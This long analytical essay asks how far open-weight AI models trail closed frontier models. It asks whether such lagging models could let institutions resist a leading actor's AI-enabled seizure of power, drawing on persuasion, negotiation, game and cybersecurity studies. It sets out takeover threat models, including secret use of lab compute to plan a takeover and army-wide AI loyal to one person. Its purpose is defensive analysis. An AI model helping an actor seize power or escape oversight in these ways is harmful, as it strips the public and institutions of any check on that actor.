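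The history helps explain why estimates from different months disagree. A closed laboratory finds a new way to train models and jumps ahead, the others work out how it did so, and the lag shrinks until the next jump. R1 followed o1-preview unusually quickly, which may be why the lag was so short in January 2025. An estimate made then would have understated the lag over the following year.

Reports from the end of 2026 also leave it unclear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The article suggests that the lag could grow to nine months, from the three to six that Mozilla had estimated in September, because the United States has made it harder for Chinese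 developers to rent advanced chips abroad and closed laboratories have made it harder to train on their models' outputs. The nine-month lag is a forecast, though, and nobody has measured it yet.

A few days later, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the same Kimi K3.1 Pro only 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. An 18-point gap and a three-month lag could both be right if closed models had improved very quickly during the autumn. The choice of tests probably matters too. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its index, and Chinese models did slightly worse on the tests it added, including one that measures how often a model makes things up.

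### Adding the time before release

All of these estimates measure the lag from a closed model's release, so they leave out the time when only the laboratory that built it had access. Epoch AI also warns that it can't score models that closed laboratories never release.

The leader's real advantage in time is the published lag plus the period when only the leader had the closed model. Even if the open model's developer also finished it months before release, those months shouldn't be subtracted, because defenders can't use the model until they have the weights.

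It is difficult to find out how long laboratories hold finished models before releasing them. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before it released Fable.

CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2, which came out 187 days earlier. If OpenAI had been able to use GPT-5.2 for 114 days before releasing it, then OpenAI reached that level of capability 301 days (187 + 114) before the public had an open model that matched it, and the lag would be about ten months instead of about six. If the delay before release had been 218 days, as it was for GPT-4, the lag would be more than thirteen months.

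The correction for GPT-5.2 may well be smaller than 114 days, since a delay that long would mean OpenAI had finished the model in August 2025, within two weeks of releasing GPT-5. Laboratories that release new models every few weeks may not hold most of them back for four months. If OpenAI had GPT-5.2 to itself for only 50 days, the lag would be just under eight months. The end of training is also only a rough guide to when a model becomes useful, because staff can work with unfinished versions and some finished models still need a lot of adjustment.

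These delays come from companies that lose money while they wait to sell their models. A leader preparing to seize power would have an incentive to delay and might wait much longer.

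## How a lag in months becomes a gap in capability

When defenders' AI is six months behind the leader's, the capability gap depends on how much the leader's AI has improved in those six months.

### Turning months into a ratio

Suppose a measure of capability doubles every D months, and the best open model is always as good as the leader's AI was L months earlier. In L months the leader's score doubles L/D times, so the leader is ahead by a factor of

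2^(L/D).

The time horizon is one measure that suits this formula. It is the length of task that an AI can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Time horizons have recently been doubling about every four months. At that rate, the leader's time horizon is 2 times as long as the open model's if the lag is four months, 3.4 times as long at seven months and 5.7 times as long at ten. If the leader's time horizon were 40 hours, the best open model's would be 20, 12 or 7 hours, respectively.

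Even the ten-month case is realistic, given the lags on private benchmarks and the time a leader may use a model before releasing it.

Suppose progress speeds up until the time horizon doubles every month. If open models still take four months to catch up, the leader's advantage grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 16. But if the lag also shrinks to one month, the advantage stays at a factor of 2.

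| Doubling time | 1-month lag | 4-month lag | 7-month lag | 10-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.2 | 2 | 3.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 months | 1.4 | 4 | 11 | 32 |
| 1 month | 2 | 16 | 128 | 1,024 |

The gap would widen gradually. Suppose the doubling time falls overnight from four months to one while the lag stays at four months. A month later, the open model is behind by one month of fast progress and three months of slow progress. That amounts to 1.75 doublings, so the leader's time horizon is 3.4 times as long as the open model's. The ratio reaches 16 only after four months of fast progress. Defenders would therefore have a short period in which the gap was growing but still modest, although they might not know that anything had changed.

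People who expect a lead of months to be decisive usually assume that the leader will speed up and everyone else won't. So we need to know what could speed up the leader, and whether it would also help the developers of open models.

### The software intelligence explosion

The most discussed cause is AI that does AI research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase in AI capabilities that might follow once AI systems can design and build better AI systems. In a software intelligence explosion, the gains come from better algorithms and training methods. This could happen faster than growth that depends on new chips, because it doesn't require building new factories first.

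AI that helps with AI research doesn't necessarily cause an explosion in capability, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and each further gain takes more work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much AI would have to help to overcome this rising difficulty.

They measured capability with the ECI, Epoch AI's combined index. They estimate that raising a model's score by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient, meaning they need correspondingly less computing power for the same result. Research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so a 15% gain in efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. If a model that is one point better raises research effort by more than 15%, the next point arrives sooner than the last, and progress keeps accelerating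 even if the laboratory gets no more chips or staff. If the model adds less than 15%, AI still speeds up progress, but the acceleration can't sustain itself.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that once AI automates AI research, the feedback could be strong enough to cause such an explosion. Later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden, working with the research group Forethought, estimated its size and speed. They thought it would probably (about 60%) compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but gave only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. A year of progress here means a year at recent rates, from better software and more computing power combined.

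Davidson and Houlden started their model at the point where AI has completely taken over AI research. They estimated how much faster software progress would become at that point (2 to 32 times), how quickly further improvements would become harder to find, and how much more efficient software could get before it reached its limits (6 to 16 factors of ten). They ran the model many times with values from these ranges. The limits are especially speculative because they come partly from asking people how far AI could surpass the efficiency of the human brain.

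If a year of ordinary progress doubles the time horizon three times, three years of progress in one year would double it nine times. The leader's time horizon would then be 8 times as long as that of a model four months behind, and about 180 times as long as that of a model ten months behind. In the less likely case of ten years of progress in one, even a four-month lag would mean a gap of about a thousand times. These figures assume that progress is steady through the year and that open models don't get any faster at catching up.

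Other forecasters think even the smaller acceleration is unlikely in the next few years. In a 2025 survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, who have unusually good forecasting records, gave 8%. Both groups answered before AI agents did much of the work inside the laboratories.

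An intelligence explosion would also have to end, because the leader's progress would slow as it approached the limits of what better software could do on its chips. Open models would then have a chance to catch up. The gap might therefore be temporary, but that would not help if the leader needed its advantage for only a few months.

### Whether AI research is accelerating already

Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is still too weak to sustain itself. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. In a 2026 Anthropic survey, engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well below the required 15%.

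Even 9% is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that AI sped up the staff's work by about 1.55 times, which would be only about 3% per point. Research also depends on experiments that run on expensive chips, so making people faster doesn't speed up research by the same amount.

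But an average over 16 points can hide a recent change. If AI contributed almost nothing until the last three points and then produced the whole 1.55-fold gain, the rate over those three would be about 16% per point. Nobody outside the laboratories has data good enough to rule this out. Cunningham and colleagues also think the effect of each point is probably growing. Two of the economists, writing for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, called their calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

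The laboratories' own figures show that AI is taking over research tasks quickly. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude completed most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude wasn't fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

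The share of work that AI leads doesn't measure the speed of research. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI also speeds up some of the remaining work, but people still have to check results and wait for experiments. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic concluded that the model wasn't close to replacing its research staff and hadn't caused a dramatic acceleration. OpenAI, which aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its researchers' use of agents.

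The published scores are also ambiguous. The forecasting newsletter article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* examined Anthropic's results for Mythos Preview. Anthropic put the model 5.8 points above the straight line that its earlier models had followed. That line rose by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos arrived about five months early. But Anthropic then released Opus 4.7, which was close to the old line. Mythos may simply have been a larger model that took more computing power to train. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly.

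Defenders can't reliably infer from the speed of progress when the feedback takes over. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a simple model to show that AI progress can become self-amplifying before anyone sees an acceleration. Progress can also be fast for other reasons, such as more productive research overall. But the cause doesn't affect the size of the gap. If the leader doubles its capability every month and open models remain four months behind, the leader is 16 times as capable whether or not its progress can sustain itself.

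### Why the leader could pull away

The leader does its research with its best AI, while everyone else uses an open model or whatever the leader has released. People worry that this advantage will compound. If better AI makes research faster, the leader improves faster and then has even better AI for its next round of research.

OpenAI's researchers may have used much more AI after getting a new model that outsiders were still waiting for. The software developer Willison (2026) discussed an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August, with most of the rise coming after late July. Willison's best guess is that staff had just got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The chart does not show how much their research improved.

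The leader may also have more chips, which it can use to run AI researchers and to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues note that better AI brings in more revenue or investment, which pays for more chips. In a software intelligence explosion lasting a few months, followers would have little time to build data centres, so they would mostly be limited to the chips they had at the start.

A follower with fewer chips may also get less use out of the leader's ideas. In research that Cunningham and colleagues cite, algorithmic improvements cut the computing power needed for the early stage of training by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale, but only 1.5 a year at small scale. Some of the best ideas seem to work well only in very large training runs. That could be partly because laboratories with growing supplies of chips had little reason to look for methods that work well with few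 chips.

Finally, automation could make secrets easier to keep. Some employees who discover how to train a better model eventually move to other companies and take that knowledge with them. If AI agents make most of the discoveries, fewer people may understand them well enough to do this. In August 2026, Anthropic already had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time.

### Why followers could keep up

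Followers have advantages too, and some would grow if progress sped up. A better algorithm lets anyone who knows how it works train an equally capable model with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that the computing power needed for a given capability falls about threefold to tenfold a year. At those rates, a developer that matches the leader's model six months later needs about 32% to 58% of the computing power the leader used. If AI research made algorithms improve several times faster, the computing power followers need could also fall several times faster, provided they learned about the new algorithms.

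Copying can also save a lot of research. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public project in which people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reported that 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, and that contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Someone who starts now can use the 82 improvements without repeating the failed experiments.

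OpenAI seems to have had a similar ratio of exploration to final results. It used about 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. A follower who knew exactly what OpenAI had learned might save much of that 90%. But Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that Chinese companies, which build many of the leading open models, split their computing power in about the same way. These companies either don't know enough about what the leaders did or still need many experiments to make it work themselves.

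Open developers can also use AI to do research. Their models may be weaker than the leader's, but a model a few months behind would still be much better than no AI researcher. They can also learn from published papers, hire people from the leading laboratories, and train on the outputs of the leader's models, although this last method, called distillation, becomes harder if the leader stops giving outsiders access.

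These advantages would shorten some parts of the lag more than others. Followers need time to learn what the leader did, find enough computing power, train a model, test it and publish the weights. Faster progress could make the computing power affordable sooner, and AI agents could speed up much of the engineering. But long training runs would still take time, and followers couldn't copy the leader's methods until someone revealed them.

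For example, suppose a four-month lag consists of two months that shrink in proportion to the leader's doubling time and two months that don't change. If the doubling time falls from four months to one, the lag falls to two and a half months. The leader's advantage is then a factor of 5.7, well above 2 but well below 16.

An outcome between the two extremes seems more likely than either one while ideas still leak out and the leader keeps selling its models. If the leader hides both its models and its methods, the lag could stay at four months or grow. Open models would then fall furthest behind when people most want them as a check.

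### Why a ratio of scores isn't a ratio of power

A leader whose AI has a time horizon 16 times as long isn't necessarily 16 times as powerful, and even the number 16 depends on the choice of measure.

If an open model trails the leader by four months, the leader's time horizon is about twice as long. The leader's ECI score rises 14 points a year, so it gains less than 5 points in those four months. Cunningham and colleagues define capability as e (about 2.7) raised to the power of the ECI score, which simplifies their equations, and by that definition the leader would be about 100 times as capable. All three figures compare the same two models, and the economists' result doesn't depend on which scale they use.

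Percentages can be just as misleading. Stanford HAI (2026) put the best closed model 3.3% ahead of the best open one in March 2026 on the Arena leaderboard, which ranks models by people's votes between pairs of answers. The closed model had 1,503 points, so the gap was about 48 points. Under the formula used for chess ratings, people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57% of the time. But the percentage lead depends on where the scale starts, which is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the same votes would give a lead of about 2%.

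We can measure power more closely by asking how much extra computing power a defender would need to make up for a weaker model. Cunningham and colleagues treat the total work AI can do as depending on both the model's quality and the computing power used to run it. The estimates they use imply that each ECI point is worth about 16% to 35% more computing power. By that measure, a model 8 points behind, the average gap Epoch AI found for open models in early 2026, would need 3 to 11 times as much computing power to do the same amount of work. If the gap grew to 24 points, it would need about 40 to 1,300 times as much.

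These figures are very rough because they come from two older studies of different tasks and models. They also rest on the assumption that quantity can replace quality. That may be reasonable for searching a million documents, since the work can be split among many copies of a weaker model, but it fails if the task needs an idea that none of the copies can produce. The leader may also have more computing power. With ten times the chips and an 8-point lead, it could do roughly 30 to 110 times as much AI work as its opponents.

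The value of that work depends on what the AI is good at. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful across the economy. AI can practise most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, including mathematics and much of programming. A software intelligence explosion could therefore put the leader far ahead in those areas while its AI improved much more slowly at judging how generals or voters would react. The lead could also be broad, since an AI that is very good at research might discover a way to learn unfamiliar skills quickly.

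Progress in AI research could stall when one part of the work remains difficult. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing power for that process to zero, training would become only twice as efficient. The leader might therefore make very large gains on one kind of algorithm and still get a much smaller improvement in the finished model.

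A leader also needs people, money and equipment to turn better AI into control over a country. An AI with sixteen times the time horizon doesn't give the leader sixteen times as many soldiers, and the leader can't build weapons faster than its factories allow. But a small advantage can be enough if it helps the leader find a single flaw that lets it disable its opponents' defences. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues from earlier conquests that modest technological leads have sometimes been decisive.

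## Which kinds of resistance need only enough capability

A capability gap hurts the leader's opponents only when the leader can use its better AI to make their task harder. We can check this for any act of resistance by imagining that the leader's AI improves while the defender's AI stays fixed. The act is a case of absolute sufficiency if the defender's chance of success stays the same, and a case of relative advantage if that chance falls.

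In CAISI's scoring formula, a model's chance of success depends on how far its capability exceeds the task's difficulty, δ. When a hospital needs to summarise patient notes, δ is a fixed number. When a defender with capability d has to outwit a leader with capability ℓ, the leader takes the place of the task, and we could write the defender's chance as

1 / (1 + e^(ℓ − d)).

If the two sides start level, the defender succeeds half the time. If the defender then gains nothing, its chance falls to 27% when the leader gains one unit and to 12% when the leader gains two.

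Suppose open models keep improving but always trail by the same distance. Their chance of solving any fixed task rises towards certainty because d grows while δ stays the same, but their chance of winning the contest doesn't change because ℓ grows as fast as d. Steady releases therefore let defenders do more and more fixed tasks without making them more likely to beat the leader directly.

| Act of resistance | Defender's chance as the leader's AI improves | What applies |
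|---|---|---|
| Keeping hospitals, courts and firms running after a cut-off | Stays the same, unless the leader attacks their computers | Absolute sufficiency |
| Searching public records that people have already copied | Stays the same | Absolute sufficiency |
| Searching records the leader writes later | Falls | Relative advantage |
| Drafting a legal challenge | Stays the same if the breach is clear, falls if the law is arguable | Both |
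| Organising | Stays the same for open activity, falls for secret activity | Both |
| Answering mass persuasion | Probably falls, but slowly | Relative advantage |
| Negotiating with the leader | Falls for the share of the gains, but not for refusing a ruinous deal | Both |
| Planning against the leader's strategy | Falls, probably most in complicated situations | Relative advantage |

The entries on persuasion, negotiation and planning draw on experiments. The others rest on reasoning about what the tasks involve.

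### Keeping institutions running

Hospitals that lose access to a closed model can switch to an open one to transcribe consultations, summarise notes and arrange appointments. The open model stays good enough for this work even as the leader's AI improves.

In his Interconnects conversation with Lambert, Ball compares AI models to iPhones. Each new iPhone once seemed a dramatic improvement, but he thinks most people now find the iPhone good enough. He suspects that much consumer use of AI is "essentially glorified Google search", and it isn't obvious to him how much better a model can get at that. Lambert sees diminishing returns even in engineering. He says that going from no software engineers to a hundred is an enormous gain, but that people may struggle to make good use of ten thousand. If that is right, an institution gets most of the benefit from the first competent model it can run.

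But Lambert wasn't persuaded by the iPhone comparison. Even if a product stops improving, competitors may still be unable to match it, and he thinks no other company sells a phone nearly as good as Apple's. Ball himself finds the American closed models far ahead in coding agents, so some users would notice the loss immediately.

How much capability is enough also depends on how heavily an institution relied on the better model before the cut-off. A programmer who reads every change can work with an older model and correct its mistakes. A firm that has dismissed most of its programmers and lets agents work unattended may find that the older model can't do the job.

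An open model may be good enough to run a company's payroll and answer its customers, but the company could gradually lose business to a rival that still has access to the leader's AI. The open model is enough to keep the company open for a few months, which may be all that matters during a power grab, but perhaps not enough for it to prosper for years.

### Finding and challenging illegal acts

Suppose a minister has been sending public money to friends' companies. The contracts, payments and company registers are public, and a journalist has copied them. An open model that can match names and dates across a million documents may find the pattern, and the leading AI actor can't make the copied documents harder to read by improving its own AI.

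The leader could use its AI to make future documents harder to investigate. It could split payments into unremarkable amounts, write plausible reasons for them and check whether the open models the journalist uses would notice anything. It could also publish so much irrelevant material that searching it becomes expensive. The journalist would then be trying to detect deception by a better AI, and a fixed level of skill would no longer be enough. This is one reason to copy records early. Another is that the leader might stop publishing them.

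A legal challenge has some fixed requirements, such as stating the facts, citing the right law and filing on time, and an open model could help a small charity meet them. If a minister plainly exceeded his powers in making an order, a better government brief may not save it. If the law is unclear, the government's better AI matters more, because it might find stronger precedents or anticipate the charity's arguments. The government could also file more documents than the charity's lawyers can answer.

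A trailing open model is much better suited to resistance that can take place in the open than to resistance that needs secrecy. It can translate leaflets, draw up rotas and answer volunteers' questions about a public strike, however good the government's AI is. But organisers who need secrecy have to hide their plans from a government whose AI may be reading messages and looking for suspicious patterns.

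### Answering mass persuasion

When a leader uses chatbots to win over the public, it competes with opponents who want the same people to reach the opposite conclusion. Having a better model may help less in this contest than we might expect.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK talk with one of 19 language models, each told to argue for a particular position on a political issue. Across the conditions, these people agreed with the position an average of 9.4 points more, on a scale from 0 to 100, than people who hadn't had a persuasive conversation.

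Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in training computing power was associated with a gain of 1.59 points. Further training could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of the same size but with different post-training differed by 3.5 points, more than the 3.19-point gain predicted from a hundredfold increase in computing power.

Llama 3.1-8B, an open model small enough to run on a laptop, also did surprisingly well. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind. At every turn, Llama wrote at least 12 replies and the reward model picked one. Llama's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

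This result is less encouraging for defenders with little computing power than it looks, because the reward model was a modified version of GPT-4o. Defenders who had lost access to closed models would have to build an open replacement, and they would need data on which arguments had changed people's minds. The original was trained on data from more than 56,000 conversations. A newer version of GPT-4o also shifted people's views by nearly 12 points, so Llama hadn't caught up with the best closed model in the study.

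A more recent study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who were paid to prepare. Although the debaters chose the issues, AI changed people's opinions by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

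The AI seems to have won mostly by giving people more information. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37, and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People were about as likely to be swayed by false claims as by true ones.

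An opposition that relied only on human volunteers would therefore be at a serious disadvantage in written conversations. But open models can also write long replies quickly, so using one should remove much of that disadvantage. Having some AI instead of none probably matters more than having the best AI. The opposition could also use an open model to argue its case even if the companies that control the best closed models refused to let it use theirs for that.

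Neither study had two AI systems try to persuade the same person of opposite things, so we don't know how large the leader's advantage would be in a direct contest. Even a small advantage could decide a close vote. The timing of the conversation could matter more than the model, since most of the effect wears off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A leader that controlled the main messaging services could make sure its chatbot spoke to voters last.

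### Bargaining with the leader

A defender may have to negotiate, for example over how much oversight a parliament keeps or what a foreign government pays for access to AI. Researchers have mostly studied simpler bargaining over prices, where one side's gain is the other's loss. *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025) reports that stronger models consistently got more than weaker ones in its simulated games.

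In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), models bought and sold cars, electronics and houses. When DeepSeek's R1 was the buyer, weaker sellers received on average 9.5% less for the same goods than another copy of R1 did. The worst seller, GPT-3.5, received about 14% less. Weaker buyers lost less, paying R1 only 1% to 2% more than another copy of R1 did. R1 is an open model and GPT-3.5 is a closed one about two years older, so these losses come from a difference in skill, not from which model was open. That difference in skill is also much larger than a lag of a few months would normally produce.

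These losses show what happens when the defender's AI gets worse, but the test requires holding the weaker model fixed and changing its opponent. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the average discount varied by as much as 14.9 percentage points depending on which model was selling. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, it varied by only 2.6 points across buyers. GPT-3.5 was a poor seller and gave every buyer large discounts, so the small variation does not show that it was capable enough. A defender's result can stay the same as the leader improves either because the defender is safe or because it is already losing badly.

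In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's models traded 69 employees' belongings. Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 would have, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so each difference was more than 10%. Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65.

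The employees didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant a deal was fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. A political negotiator using a weaker model might also sign a bad agreement and believe it was fair.

Avoiding a disastrous agreement seems to depend more on reaching a fixed level of capability. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations in which AI buyers and sellers had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the strongest. A defender could protect even a weak model from this mistake with ordinary software that rejects any money-losing contract.

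How the two sides divided the gains was harder to predict. Within one company's models, the more capable one usually got more, but this didn't hold across companies. When the strongest models from Alibaba, OpenAI and Google bargained with each other, Alibaba's Qwen did worst as a seller, keeping 27% of the gains, while Google's model kept 48%. The split depended even more on what the models were told about how much each side would lose from delay. Liang and Xu found that these instructions explained about 90% of the variation in the split that the experiment's settings produced. In standard bargaining theory, the side that loses less by waiting gets more. An opposition that has to reach agreement before a takeover becomes irreversible would therefore be in a weak position even with the best model.

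Open models do well when the other side doesn't improve. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had 13 models bargain with the same simulated opponent, which followed fixed rules. The open model GLM-5.1 captured 68.6% of the available gains, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 (69.4%) and more than GPT-5.5 (60.6%). It also never made a deal when no price could suit both sides. An open model like this could handle routine negotiations with a supplier well, but the benchmark didn't test how it would do against a leader that studied its habits and trained a model to exploit them.

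### Planning against the leader's strategy

Davidson worries that the head of a laboratory could secretly use 1% of its computing power to plan a takeover. He told 80,000 Hours that, with superhuman AI, this could be like having a million brilliant people work on the plan. Opponents would have to guess the plan and respond in time, and every improvement in the AI doing the planning would make that harder.

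Games give some evidence of how much a better planner gains. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) used a program that invents new two-player betting games with hidden cards, so that models can't have memorised how to play them. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches of 50 of these games. The gap between the best and worst models was 3.3 chips per game overall and 5.6 on the eight hardest games, or 1.7 times as large. Some of this increase came from higher stakes, and after adjusting for those, the gap was 1.35 times as large. Stronger models gained most in games where the best move depended on what might happen several steps later, as it does in much political planning.

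The best open model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, was 0.67 chips per game behind the top-ranked GPT-6 Astra. The tournament didn't include the strongest recent open models, such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, so the current gap may be smaller. Astra was only 0.08 chips ahead of GPT-5.4, which came out about six months earlier. That difference is well within the margin of error, so a six-month lag doesn't always put the older model at a clear disadvantage.

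In a simple enough game, a gap in capability may not matter. Two people who both know how to play noughts and crosses will always draw, and neither can do better by becoming cleverer. Many games in which one player's gain is the other's loss have an equilibrium strategy, which guarantees a certain average result against any opponent. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated these strategies for 27 games. The frontier models did as well as perfect play would allow, and weaker models did worse. In such games, further improvements in the leader's AI would not hurt a defender whose AI had reached that standard.

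But a power grab has no agreed rules, and people can join or change sides at any time. Nobody can calculate a strategy that guarantees a good result, so better planning can probably keep helping the leader for much longer.

Defenders may be able to make up for weaker AI with information. In another part of the study, models gained about 0.7 chips per game when the researchers told them exactly how their opponent, a fixed computer program, would play. The gap between Gemma and Astra is about the same size. An official who leaked the leader's plans might help defenders as much as a better model would.

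However, if the leader knows which open model its opponents use, it can download the same weights, describe the opponents' situation and see what the model recommends. The opponents can't do this with the leader's private model. They could make their plans less predictable by giving the open model information the leader doesn't have, training it further in private, or choosing at random between several good options.

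### When the leader chooses the contest

Trailing models would be most useful against a power grab that its opponents could stop without outwitting anyone. As Wiblin pointed out to Davidson, even a dictator can't collect all the taxes or hold all the guns himself. He needs officials and soldiers to cooperate. A soldier who understands that an order is illegal can refuse it without having better AI than the general who gave it. If open models keep services running and help people find out what is happening, enough soldiers and officials might refuse for the attempt to fail.

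Opponents can also make some contests depend less on the quality of each side's AI. Limits on speed and length removed the AI's advantage over expert debaters in the 2026 persuasion study. Courts already limit the length of briefs, and a public meeting can give both sides the same time to speak. These rules work only while someone independent of the leader can enforce them.

But the leading actor can choose how to seek power. Davidson describes three routes: subverting the existing army, building a new armed force, and winning office and then removing the limits on it. If open models protect a country's hospitals and courts from a cut-off, a sensible actor will instead look for a route where its better AI gives it an advantage.

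A trailing model is a strong check when it protects something the leader has to overcome, but a weak one when the leader can go around it. Suppose a leader could try any one of four plans. Three would certainly fail because open models are good enough to defeat them, and the fourth has a 60% chance of success. The average chance is only 15%, but a leader who knows the odds will pick the fourth plan and succeed 60% of the time. If all four were instead necessary steps in a single plan, defeating any one of them would be enough to stop the leader.

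Leaders today would find it very hard to do without the cooperation of officials and soldiers. But on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Wiblin and Davidson consider a future in which AI does almost all the useful work in the economy and the army and remains loyal to one person. A leader with such AI wouldn't need many people to obey, so telling people the truth would do much less to stop that leader.

A leader that can't switch off the hospital's open model can still try to break into the computers that run it. The hospital would then have to defend itself against an attacker with better AI.

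## Defending against an attacker with stronger AI

The hospital's chances depend both on how good each side's AI is and on whether it is easier to break into computers or to protect them. Researchers call the second factor the offence-defence balance, which *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) defines as the "relative ease of carrying out and defending against attacks". A hospital with last year's model might hold off a leader with this year's if defence is much easier, but even an equally good model might not be enough if attack is much easier.

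The balance between attack and defense can shift as both sides invest more. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) presents simple models of ground invasions and of cyberattacks that use undiscovered software flaws. In both models, increasing investment by both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

An analogy is two armies facing each other across a long border. When both are small, the defender can't guard the whole border, so the attacker can mass its troops at a gap. Those gaps disappear when both armies are large, because the defender can then cover the whole border.

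AI that searches software cheaply is like a very large investment by everyone who uses it, so it could push software security into the range where further growth in investment helps the defender. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) adds the condition that defenders must invest too, since the attacker gains if only the attacker invests.

### Counting the flaws an attacker can use

Suppose a hospital's software has 1,000 flaws. The attacker can find 90% of them. The defender, searching independently, finds and repairs 70% before the attacker can use them. The attacker would have had 900 flaws to use, but the defender has already closed 70% of those, so 270 are left. If the defender finds 99%, only 9 are left. In general, with N flaws, an attacker who finds a share a and a defender who first repairs a share d, the number of usable flaws is

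N × a × (1 − d).

Improving the attacker's AI does not change this number much. Even an attacker who could find all 1,000 flaws could use only the 300 that the first defender hasn't repaired, or the 10 that the second hasn't.

The table below compares two attackers. One is as good at finding flaws as the defender, and the other performs as if it ran the defender's search twice. If the defender finds 70% of the flaws, for example, the stronger attacker finds 70% on its first search and 70% of the remainder on its second, for a total of 91%.

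| Share the defender finds and repairs | Flaws usable by an equal attacker | Flaws usable by a stronger attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 171 |
| 50% | 250 | 375 |
| 70% | 210 | 273 |
| 90% | 90 | 99 |
| 99% | 10 | 10 |

The number of usable flaws rises and then falls, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument would lead us to expect. The stronger attacker's advantage nearly disappears once the defender has found nearly all the flaws. If real software works like this, a defender with a good enough open model doesn't need to match the leader.

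But the calculation assumes that the defender is as likely to find a flaw that is hard for the attacker to find as one that is easy. If both sides instead find the easiest flaws first, the attacker finds the easiest 900 and the defender the easiest 700, which leaves 200 for the attacker. If the defender also finds the easiest 900, none are left for the attacker. The software still has 100 flaws, but they do no harm until someone gets a model good enough to find them, and the leader would probably get that model first.

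These two assumptions lead to different advice for a defender with a weaker model. If finding flaws is mostly luck, four independent searches that each find 70% of the flaws will together find 99%, so extra computing power can make up for a weaker model. If the weaker model can't understand certain flaws, running it more times won't find them.

Even nine usable flaws may be too many. If one of them gives an attacker control of the hospital's whole network, the hospital gains little from having repaired 990 others. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says security has favoured attackers so far because they "only need to find one chink in the armor". If one flaw in a hundred gives that much control, the chance of there being at least one such flaw is about 93% among 270 usable flaws and about 9% among nine.

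A 9% risk of a break-in looks acceptable to one hospital, but an attacker can try many targets. If fifty institutions with different software each faced that risk, an attacker would almost certainly break into at least one, but almost certainly not all fifty. A leader trying to silence every independent court and newspaper would need to do something closer to breaking into all fifty. If those institutions all used the same software, though, a single flaw could expose them all.

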